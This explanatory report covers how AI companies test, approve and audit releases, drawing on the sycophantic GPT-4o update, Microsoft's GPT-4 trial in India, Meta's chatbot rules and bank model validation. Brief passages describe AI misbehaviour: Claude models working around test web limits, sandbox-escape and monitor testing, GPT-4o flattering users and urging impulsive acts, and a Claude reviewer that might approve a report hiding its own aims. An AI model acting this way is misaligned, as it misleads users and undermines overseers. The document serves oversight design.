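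A safeguard with nothing to block looks the same as one that has stopped working, so even an attentive owner can't tell them apart by watching. Engineers use fault injection to find out, causing a fault on purpose to see whether the protections respond. To test a filter, an organisation could send a harmless request that the filter is known to treat as dangerous down every route once a week. The sender should check both that the filter blocked the request and that the block appeared in the log, since one setting at Anthropic disabled both blocking and logging. A working weekly check would have caught that gap after roughly 2.8 million exchanges instead of 133 million.

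Anthropic now asks partners running cybersecurity tests to verify before every evaluation that the environment has no unintended internet access. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment and try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. During the real test, a monitor should watch the model, stop the test if the model goes outside its permitted scope, and alert a person. The escape exercise tests containment but may not test whether the monitor alerts anyone. A partner could test that too by deliberately leaving open a connection to a dummy system and timing how long it takes for anyone to report it.

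People can only plant faults that they have thought of. A company therefore also needs a reviewer who has the authority to add risks to the list without the builders' agreement and have them tested before release. The reviewer should talk to people who see the system differently, such as contractors, support staff and the finance department that receives the wrong refunds. An outsider revealed Anthropic's API-key incident, and a staff member of METR, an independent evaluator, found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring within three weeks.

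Reviewers can always think of another risk to test, and most of these risks won't matter. A company could therefore reserve a fixed share of its testing, perhaps a tenth, for risks that the builders didn't choose, and track how often those tests find faults. If they find serious faults more often than the builders' own tests do, the builders' list was too narrow and the share should grow.

It is sometimes easier to close a route than to guard it. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off web access in all its internal tests in October 2026. Tests without the web are less like real use, so the company learns less about how its models behave in real use. The broadband company would lose nothing by disconnecting the call centre's old trial, but it can only do that if someone knows the trial is still connected.

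## Who may approve, delay or block a release

Suppose the broadband company's analysts now test the assistant on every route. On the call centre's connection, the assistant pays a refund to a tester pretending to be the account holder. The analysts report this on the Thursday before a Monday launch. Whether the launch goes ahead depends partly on how serious the fault is, but mostly on who has the power to stop it.

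### Advice, approval and veto

If the analysts can only give advice, the product owner may launch even when they say to wait. A launch that needs someone's approval can't go ahead until that person says yes, whereas someone with a veto can stop a launch, but it goes ahead if they say nothing.

Approval and veto powers have different effects when reviewers are busy. Suppose a reviewer has time to look at only 70% of releases before their launch dates. If every release needs the reviewer's approval, the other 30% launch late. If the reviewer only has a veto, the other 30% launch on time without review. A company can also let staff place a hold, which delays a launch for a day or two while somebody investigates.

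A test has no power to stop a release unless somebody decides beforehand which results will do so. If m is the miss rate and b is the share of failed tests that actually stop a launch, the share of faulty candidates that the company releases is

1 − (1 − m) × b.

If a test misses 10% of faulty candidates and every failure blocks a release, the company releases 10% of its faulty candidates. If managers launch anyway after half of the failures, it releases 55%. If failures never block a release, it releases every faulty candidate, and a better test would not change that, though the results may still help engineers repair the system later.

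### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

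The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement when staff tested them separately. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Four kinds of check came before the launch:

| Check | What it covered | Could a bad result block the launch? | Result for this update |
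|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Not automatically | Generally good |
| Spot checks | Experts' impressions after long use, known as "vibe checks" | Not automatically | Some testers found the model slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Yes | Didn't block it |
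| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | Not automatically | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made that research part of the release process. OpenAI did measure whether its models invented facts or deceived people, but it used the results more to track progress than to block launches.

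The expert testers didn't identify the problem either. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style. So the people making the decision knew that the scores were good, that users were happy and that a few experienced colleagues felt vaguely uneasy. They launched because users had responded well, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

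### Why the numbers outweighed the testers

The blogger Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. However, the decision-makers had a lot to weigh. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI's checks produce hundreds of signals before a release. It adds that models often seem odd during development, that it's hard to say exactly what is wrong with them, and that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky".

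If a sound model is judged on 200 signals, each with a 5% chance of looking bad by luck, about ten will look bad. A company that stopped for every bad signal would almost never release anything, so its managers learn to judge the signals as a whole. But a real warning then counts as only one signal among 200, unless somebody has decided in advance to give it more weight.

In OpenAI's defence, a company can't let every subjective objection stop a launch. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would flag 30 faulty ones and 190 sound ones. If every flag blocked a launch, 86% of the blocked updates would be sound.

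The A/B test should have done little to settle the matter, though, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of ratings to judge it. If people reward flattery, this training makes a model more flattering, and the model then scores better on the test as a result. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, acknowledged that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

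A good A/B result can even slightly raise the probability that a flagged update is faulty. Suppose the fault is sycophancy, and users like 90% of faulty updates but only 70% of sound ones. Of the 220 updates that testers flagged, users would then like 27 faulty ones and 133 sound ones. A flagged update that users liked would have about a 17% chance of being faulty, up from 14% before the A/B test.

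A hold would suit this situation better than a veto or advice. Each flag would delay the update for a day or two while testers tried to measure what made them uneasy. They might write 50 messages in which somebody describes a bad plan, then compare how often the old and new versions praise the plan. If the old version praises 10 of the plans and the new one 25, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the follow-up test caught 80% of the flagged faulty updates and wrongly stopped 5% of the sound ones, the company would stop 24 faulty updates and about 10 sound ones.

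That is still fewer than half of the 50 faulty updates, because the testers didn't flag the rest or the follow-up missed them. OpenAI's testers might also have spent the two days measuring tone, because tone bothered them most. But OpenAI already employed researchers who studied emotional reliance and could probably have suggested better questions.

### Whether OpenAI's changes held

OpenAI promised to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block one. It said it would block launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and to publish known limitations with even small updates.

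The best evidence that these promises had some effect came in September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of its dishonesty. Testing had revealed that fault, so the decision did not test the harder promise, which was to stop a launch because experienced people are uneasy even when the test results look good.

Outsiders can't easily check the harder promise, because an update that a company stops early usually leaves no public trace. A published sycophancy score would show that OpenAI now runs the test, but not what score would stop a release or who could waive the rule. OpenAI could publish how many updates testers flagged each year and what happened to them, without revealing anything about unreleased products.

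### Microsoft's test in India

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models before their first release, according to Microsoft. The next year, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on people in India through Bing without the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, first made this public in June 2024, in a New York Times story reprinted by the NZ Herald. He said that the safety board had learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and had then done nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the model more widely. Microsoft replied that the Indian test hadn't used any OpenAI model. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says that a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 found that OpenAI had advised against the test, and that Microsoft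 then confirmed it had used GPT-4. So for almost two years, nobody outside the two companies could tell whether the sign-off had been necessary or whether it had happened.

At the May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the company's preparations for more powerful AI, said the model itself was probably not very dangerous. She was worried about the precedent, and said the company needed safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. People who skip a review can't know how dangerous a model is, because the review is how they are supposed to find out.

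OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the safety board had approved. One of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about the Indian test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, hadn't mentioned it. Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed the safety board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

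McCauley and Toner were on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, and Murati had complained about his management, so they are not neutral witnesses. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), though Musk's case was mainly about OpenAI's change from a research charity to a business. A written record of each approval, open to every director, would have settled most of these disputes quickly.

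The requirement for Deployment Safety Board approval depended on people remembering it and choosing to follow it. Microsoft had the model and could run it without asking anyone. Software companies often prevent this by building a release system that automatically blocks any version that lacks its own approval. A developer that hands its model to a partner would need the same control on the partner's system, and should negotiate it before the handover.

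### Meta's rules for chatbots

At Meta, the right departments approved chatbot rules that the company later said were wrong. In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out acceptable behaviour for Meta's chatbots. It allowed them to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children, as reported in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

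Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the passages were mistakes and contradicted company policy, which prohibited sexualised content about children. The approvers had evidently either missed the contradiction or accepted it. Reuters didn't report which departments had read which passages, or whether anyone had objected.

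Several signatures can give less protection than one. Suppose a careful reviewer who is solely responsible for a long document would miss 10% of its bad passages. If three reviewers share the job and each relies on the other two, they may each miss 60%. Even if their mistakes are independent, about 22% of the bad passages (0.6³) would get past all three. Reviewers from different departments also check for different things. A lawyer may sign because a passage is legal and an engineer because a chatbot can follow it, though neither has said that it's acceptable. It helps if reviewers who sign also state which pages they read and what question they were answering.

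This error was especially damaging because Meta's staff and contractors used the document to decide what was acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. A tester who applied the rules perfectly would have passed a chatbot that flirted with a child. More testing under the same rules would not have caught the error, so someone had to question the rules themselves. A journalist did so within weeks, which suggests that a child safety specialist could have done so before the approval.

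### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, staff put the results of dangerous-capability tests into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend deployment, more tests or stronger safeguards. It sends all its recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. The group also commits in advance to keeping its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

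The advisory group has no veto. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees major releases (OpenAI, 2025). The committee can delay a launch over safety concerns, an authority the company gave it in 2024 (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*). It can use that authority only if it hears about a problem in time.

OpenAI records the reports sent to the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) also requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Listing these conditions is a good requirement because they show the people who monitor the model what to look for.

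Most of these procedures would not have applied to the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The Preparedness Framework covers releases that might reach a dangerous level of ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement, and OpenAI had removed persuasion from it in the same month as the update. The 2026 document includes harmful manipulation, but OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release. The promised behaviour approval is therefore a separate process, and OpenAI has told the public less about who runs it.

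It's also unclear who prepares the advisory group's evidence. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

At Anthropic, the board normally sees a risk report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. But if the company's argument for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger its model adds to what rivals' models already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve, according to GovAI. Anthropic is right to require more approvals in that case, since every developer is tempted by that argument.

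Since April 2026 the trust has also had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewer, according to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy. An outside review gives the trustees better information, but it is still advice. Employees can report breaches of the policy, and since early 2026 they can also ask informally whether something would be a breach. That probably encourages people to speak up earlier, because asking a question takes less courage than accusing a colleague.

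Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework left release decisions to internal councils, including one for the safety of highly capable AI. It didn't explain who could overrule a council that refused to approve a release.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who give final approval for a release are also responsible for revenue. One argument for this is that a chief executive has to answer for the whole company, including the damage from a disaster, while a product owner may think only about one launch. Somebody also has to weigh safety against everything else. But a chief executive who has announced a launch date is under much the same pressure as a product owner, so it then matters whether anyone else can block the release.

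### Designing a sign-off

Before it sees any scores, the company should write down which results will stop a launch. The broadband company might require 95% accuracy on at least 200 refund questions, and no refunds to impostors in 300 attempts. Passing the second test would show, with 95% confidence, that the assistant pays fewer than 1% of impostors like those in the test. The criteria can also include judgement, such as a rule that any two of the company's three testers can hold a launch by saying that the new version is worse than the old one.

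OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows why it matters when a company changes its release rules. Its Preparedness Framework had said that OpenAI expected to update the rules before any model reached the "Critical" level of danger. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the rules at that point. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. Anyone who rewrites rules while a particular model is waiting knows what each wording would mean for that model, even though a rewrite after a break-in may well make the rules stricter. A company can protect itself by applying the stricter of the old and new rules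 to any model already in testing.

The person who approves a launch should be outside the product chain, meaning their pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. At the broadband company, this rules out the product owner and the head of customer service, who wants shorter queues. The finance director is a better choice because finance pays for wrong refunds. But a finance director might be too strict, since refunds the assistant wrongly refuses cost finance nothing, so the criteria should cover those too. The approver also needs time to read the evidence and the right to see the raw results.

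An approval should name the exact version, including its standing instructions and connected tools. At the broadband company, a developer rewrote the assistant's instructions two days after the tests. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, as saying that the GPT-4o update launched with a system message (standing instructions) that had unintended effects. If any of these parts change, the approval should lapse until the evaluation team decides which tests to repeat.

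People who disagree with a release should be able to submit a written objection in their own words, unedited, and the approver should answer it in writing before the launch. In the GPT-4o case, the decision-makers already knew about the testers' unease, so a written record might not have changed their minds. It would still have been useful later, because after a few dozen launches a company can compare the objections with what happened and learn whose unease tends to predict a fault.

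Some disagreements need to go past the chief executive to the board. OpenAI's directors relied largely on Altman for information about what the safety board had approved, and McCauley testified that they didn't trust that information enough to make informed decisions. An approver who is overruled should therefore be able to reach a named director within a day or two, since full boards may meet only a few times a year. Directors should also be able to read the approval log without asking management, and internal auditors can check that it's complete. This route is best kept for overrides and for objections by the approver, because directors would soon stop reading disputes if every small one went to the board.

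Every company will sometimes override its own rules, and when a rule allows no exceptions, people tend to hide the ones they make. The log should state who made each override, which rule it set aside and why, and when it ends. A company that grants two overrides a month and never ends any will have 48 in force after two years, but if each lasts 60 days it will have about four at a time, few enough for one person to track. The setting that left Anthropic's contractors without filters for eleven months was in effect an override with no end date. With a 60-day limit, somebody would have had to renew it about five times, and would have had a reason each time to ask what it did.

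Anthropic has published something close to an override log. In October 2024 it listed cases from the previous year in which it hadn't fully followed its own policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that all the cases posed minimal risk, and it extended the three-month interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The extension may have been sensible, since rushed tests miss more. But if a company relaxes a rule whenever it breaks one, its compliance record can improve even if its testing doesn't, so somebody other than the team that missed the deadline should approve the change.

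Blocking a release is much easier when there is something else to launch. Before GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, OpenAI's leaders agreed that if the last tests showed anything alarming, the company would release an earlier version that the team had already tested. A company representative described this plan to the Washington Post, in the story the Sun Journal reprinted. The tests were hurried, but with this plan OpenAI might still have met its launch date after a bad result.

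The broadband company could do the same with the fault its analysts reported on Thursday. One refund to an impostor breaks the rule, so the finance director would not approve the full version. On Monday the company would launch the assistant with the refund tool switched off, a version the analysts have also tested, and human agents would handle refund requests. If the product owner wanted the tool back before the analysts had rerun the 300 attempts, the chief executive could override the rule for 60 days, with the finance director's objection recorded and a copy sent to the board.

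## Independent review inside the organisation

The finance director who approves the broadband company's assistant doesn't gain from the launch, but may not be able to tell a good test from a bad one. If the analysts have made a mistake, the director will probably sign anyway. The company therefore needs someone else who knows enough about testing to find the analysts' mistakes. Banks have employed people to do this kind of work for decades.

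### Model validation in banks

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan, value their investments and estimate how much they could lose in a bad week. Employees called model validators check the models their colleagues build. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on this work. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

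Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default within a year. Under the OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), validators first examine the model's design, including whether the borrowers in the data resemble the bank's own. Once the model is in use, they monitor it in case the bank starts lending to people the model wasn't designed for, and they compare its predictions with actual defaults. If 4% of the borrowers default, and errors like that persist, the bank should adjust or rebuild the model.

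Independent review depends on what the regulators called "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It requires the right incentives, competence and influence. Validators' incentives are better if they don't build or use the model, as a general rule, and don't have "a stake in whether a model is determined to be valid". The regulators also wanted validators' pay to depend on the quality of their reviews. Competent validators understand both the mathematics and the business that uses the model. To have influence, they need explicit authority to challenge developers and to take problems to more senior staff, and the bank's control staff should be able to restrict a model's use.

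Competence mostly determines what share of faults validators find, incentives what share of those they report, and influence what share of the reports managers act on. As in the earlier comparison of inside and outside evaluators, these shares multiply, so a bank can't make up for a missing condition by improving the other two. If validators find 90% of faults and report 90% of those, but managers act on only 20% of the reports, the bank fixes about 16% of its faults. Even if validators found and reported every fault, the bank would fix only 20%.

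A validation team's influence is hard to see on an organisation chart, so the regulators suggested looking for cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. AI developers could count such cases too. If an evaluation team has reviewed forty releases and none changed as a result, it's more likely that the team finds little or is ignored than that every release was excellent.

A bank can compare its predictions with outcomes because it sees thousands of borrowers repay or default every year. If someone collects the complaints, an AI developer can do the same for common faults such as wrong refunds, but not for rare catastrophes.

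### The London Whale

Independent reviewers at JPMorgan Chase began checking a new risk model in November 2011, seven months after the guidance was issued. The following year, the bank lost about $6.2 billion on trades whose risk the model was supposed to measure.

The bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed the bank's own investments, made the trades. One of its London traders became known as the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. The office traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. According to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), its portfolio of these contracts had made about $2 billion between 2007 and 2011, with a profit every year. Partly because of that record, the bank examined the office less strictly than it did the businesses that dealt with clients.

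The bank limited its value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in twenty. Early in 2012, VaR went over the limit. Senior management temporarily raised the limit for the whole bank because it expected the office's new model to produce a lower figure. The Model Review Group, which was independent of the traders, approved that model in late January.

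Approval therefore solved a problem for senior management as well as for the traders. The bank's fuller report, published in January 2013, found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of this pressure and may have been more willing to overlook flaws. They focused on the model's method and on test results that the trading office supplied. They also left the office to run the old and new models side by side, and assumed that its systems were as reliable as those in the client businesses. The office's own risk managers also relied on the traders' tests.

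The model ran on spreadsheets that contained mistakes. According to the 2013 report, one formula divided the change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the formula would give a change of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The mistake halved an estimate of how much prices moved, so the portfolio looked safer than it was.

A correct version of the model would also have lowered the VaR, so the reviewers had no reason to suspect an error just because the figure fell. But an independent comparison with the daily results could have exposed a large error quickly. If gains and losses follow a bell curve, and losses should exceed the VaR one day in twenty, then an estimate half the correct size will be exceeded about one day in five, or about four days in a month of trading instead of one. The bank found the errors only in early May and then went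 back to the old model. By then it was too late, because the portfolio's net size had tripled between December and March. Poor trading decisions caused the losses, and a correct VaR might not have prevented them, but it would have given managers a reason to ask questions earlier.

A separate check on prices failed in a similar way. The traders valued their own positions, and a control group in the finance department checked that each value was close enough to the market price. If the market price of a contract is $100 and the group accepts anything from $98 to $102, a trader who values every contract at $102 passes every check and overstates the total by 2%. The bank later found emails and recordings suggesting that the traders hadn't used prices they believed they could trade at, possibly to hide part of their losses. It restated its earnings for the quarter.

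The bank's model reviewers, risk managers and price checkers were formally separate from the traders but depended heavily on the traders' numbers. The regulators had anticipated this problem in 2011. They let developers and users do some validation, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks. They also warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, as the lower VaR benefited the traders.

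After the losses, JPMorgan told the Model Review Group to analyse results independently, examine the systems that a model runs on, and confirm after launch that the business had done what it promised. The bank described the losses as "an isolated failure", though it had an incentive to see them that way.

An AI company can repeat the mistake if its safety group reads only a summary from the team that trained the model. Reviewers should choose their own sample of test transcripts and rerun some of the tests, ideally ones picked at random, like the repeat readings in Gujarat.

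### What the regulators changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter document known as SR 26-2, attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept effective challenge and its three conditions but loosened many of the details.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Generally people who don't build or use the model and have no stake in the result | Experts with "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
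| What makes a good review | Critical review by objective people, which separate reporting lines may support | Rigour and effectiveness "rather than" organisational structure |
| Use before validation | When a lack of data or another limitation prevents validation, with other controls in place | Also for "an urgent business need", with appropriate controls |
| Later reviews | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
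| Internal audit | Should assess the whole system | Assesses it where the bank has given internal audit a part |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The change on reporting lines is smaller than it looks, because the regulators had already written in 2011 that independence was "not an end in itself" and that banks should judge it by actions and outcomes. But the old text described a normal arrangement, and a bank that departed from it would probably have had to explain why. In the new text, the regulators mention that developers and validators may have conflicting incentives, but let the bank decide how to respond.

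JPMorgan's losses support the emphasis on rigour, since its reviewers were separate from the traders and still failed. But rigour is hard to check from outside. An examiner can find out in an afternoon who sets a validator's pay, but has to repeat some of the validator's work to judge its quality. The exception for urgent business needs is more worrying, because a trading office over its risk limit and a product owner with a launch date both have such needs. The regulators do expect a bank using the exception to tell the relevant people about the model's limitations, and to consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

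Ignoring the new guidance is also less risky for banks, because the regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for not complying. They can still act if a bank manages its models in an unsafe or unlawful way. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The usual cut-off was $1 billion in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's version of the old guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024).

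The exclusion of AI is in a footnote and covers generative AI, which produces things such as text or images, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own. The regulators excluded both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and left each bank to decide how to control them. The 2011 guidance didn't clearly cover chatbots either, because it defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, but the regulators had added that more qualitative methods also needed rigorous controls. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they promised to request information about banks' use of AI, including both excluded kinds.

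SR 26-2 therefore helps a bank validate a model that predicts loan defaults, but not an assistant that talks to borrowers. It's reasonable not to write detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months. But a bank or an AI developer can still apply the three conditions for effective challenge, because they don't depend on the technology.

### The three lines at an AI developer

Somebody also has to check the validators. The three lines model divides up this work. The first line provides the company's products and is responsible for the risks. The second line gives the first expert help, but also monitors and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, reports to the board on whether the company is managing its risks properly. Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that most listed companies have adopted the model, and that it is especially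 popular in finance.

An AI developer could assign the roles like this:

| Role | Line | Job before a release |
|---|---|---|
| Product owner, and the staff who train the model and run its filters | First | Build and test the system, repair faults and answer for the risks that remain |
| Evaluation team | Second, if the product owner doesn't control it | Choose the decisive tests, rerun some of the builders' tests and challenge their conclusions |
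| Officer in charge of the safety framework | Second | Check the release against the company's rules and report any breach |
| Internal auditors | Third | Check that the others did what they reported, and tell the board |
| Board | Above all three | Appoint the head of internal audit and act on the findings |

The evaluation team is the hardest to place. If the product owner manages it, it belongs to the first line, whatever the company calls it. Its position can also shift if evaluators help repair a fault they found, perhaps by writing new training examples, because they are then checking their own repair when they test the next version. The banking regulators addressed a similar conflict in 2011, saying that internal auditors who helped validate models shouldn't also assess the bank's system for managing model risk. A developer could have one evaluator help with the repair and another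 run the new test.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps approve risk reports. Both look like second-line roles. They may challenge product teams well, but they cannot act as the third line, internal audit, because they take part in the decisions that auditors would examine.

Three lines can also make everyone less careful if the people in each line expect the next to catch their mistakes, as may have happened with the signatures on Meta's chatbot rules. It would help if each line had evidence that didn't come from the line before it. Evaluators can run their own tests, and auditors can compare the list of approved releases with the logs of what the company released.

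### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean a unit that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, typically through its audit committee. People often use the term more broadly, for any check that a company carries out on itself. The unit's staff check whether the company's methods for finding and controlling dangers work, but they don't have to decide whether a model is dangerous.

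Schuett thinks auditors inside a frontier AI developer could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Auditors could have helped with some of the failures described earlier. OpenAI's directors relied on the chief executive to tell them what the Deployment Safety Board had approved, but an auditor could have read the approvals and told them directly. Even an auditor with no knowledge of biology could have noticed that Anthropic's filters weren't running on its contractors' platforms.

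Auditors can also find common lapses by reading a sample of files. If a developer makes 200 changes to its live models in a year and 20 go out without the required approval, an auditor who reads 30 files chosen at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 20. A company with a dozen major releases a year could have auditors read the file for every release.

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with better financial results, stronger controls and less fraud. These studies are only modest evidence that internal audit would help AI developers, since well-run companies may be more likely to pay for good auditors. Schuett found no earlier investigation of the benefits and limits of internal audit at frontier developers.

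Schuett also admits three limits. Internal audit slows people down, because staff have to find documents and answer questions when they could be testing. Senior managers can also capture it, for example by influencing the auditors' budget or careers until the reports suit them. A board can reduce this risk by setting the head auditor's pay, deciding alone whether to dismiss them, and meeting them without the chief executive. But these measures don't help much if the chief executive dominates the board.

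Auditors are also limited by their ability to recognise bad practice. An auditor trained on accounts can confirm that a test took place, but may not notice that the testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities. People who could notice are scarce, and AI developers probably want most of them for building or testing models. This is less of a problem at the broadband company, where an ordinary auditor can learn in a day what a correct refund looks like.

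### Designing internal audit for a frontier company

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines what auditors should cover, who should employ them, how often they should carry out audits and what they should be able to see. It distinguishes between audits of a model, of the systems around it and of the company's decision-making. A model audit might check whether the model's dangerous-capability tests are valid. A systems audit would look at safeguards such as access controls and monitoring, and a decision-making audit would look at who can override a release rule.

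Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they're expensive, can delay a launch and soon go out of date. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major releases, which means about three more models come out between annual audits. Rules about who makes decisions change more slowly, and auditors already have established methods for checking them. Gomez and colleagues therefore want companies to audit different things at different intervals.

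They favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists when necessary. An outside firm might be more independent, but every extra person who sees unreleased models or security plans adds to the risk of a leak. The company could give auditors different levels of access, let them read the most sensitive material only in a controlled environment, or limit how long their access lasts. But auditors who can see only policies and summaries will miss faults that are visible in the logs, and a company could use security as an excuse for a shallow audit.

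A developer that can't audit everything at once should probably start with its systems and its decision-making. These audits are cheaper and need fewer scarce specialists, and they would be suited to catching failures like the missing filters or Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India. They would have done little about OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, because OpenAI followed its process but had no test for flattery. Finding that gap would have required someone who understood how the model behaved.

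At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was checking developers' wider controls or whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. The internal teams that six companies promised in the White House accord could do some of this checking, provided the managers whose controls they check don't set the teams' budgets or pay.

In late 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the written safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria based on practice in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and risk governance, which concerns how a company organises decisions, challenge and oversight. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would still have scored only 52%, because for many criteria no company had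 written anything that SaferAI considered adequate.

These scores measure published policies, so a company could lose points for a good practice it kept private or gain them for a promise it later broke. JPMorgan might have scored well on this kind of test in 2011, since it had an independent review group and a formal process for approving models. Low scores are still a bad sign, because a company that hasn't written down who is allowed to challenge a release will find it hard to show that anyone challenged it.

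### When the reviewer is an AI model

Anthropic has its own staff stress-test its risk reports, and in 2025 it published one team's review of its pilot report on sabotage by AI models alongside the report. The reviewers know the models well, but their incentives are mixed because they work for the company the report describes, even though they aren't responsible for the report. Publication gives them some influence, since readers can ask what the company did about each criticism. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report first, so a criticism they reject may reach the board too late to change the decision.

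For its August 2026 report, Anthropic also had a Claude model write a review, which took 24 minutes. The review described one section as more reassuring than the record supported. This kind of criticism is useful, and it tends to disappear when a finding passes through several managers.

An AI model reviewing a long report can compare every claim with the documents behind it, including the appendices that a tired colleague would skip. It costs so little that a company could check every draft. But it can judge only the records it receives, so it will probably miss a risk that nobody wrote down, whereas a human reviewer can at least ask people in other departments.

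The model's incentives are harder to judge. It has no salary or career to protect, but Anthropic trained it and can choose its instructions and the documents it sees. The report also assesses whether Claude models are trustworthy, so a Claude reviewer is close to assessing itself. If it had hidden aims, it might approve a report that wrongly found none. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to share errors, so even an honest Claude reviewer might repeat staff's mistakes if they had used Claude to help analyse the evidence.

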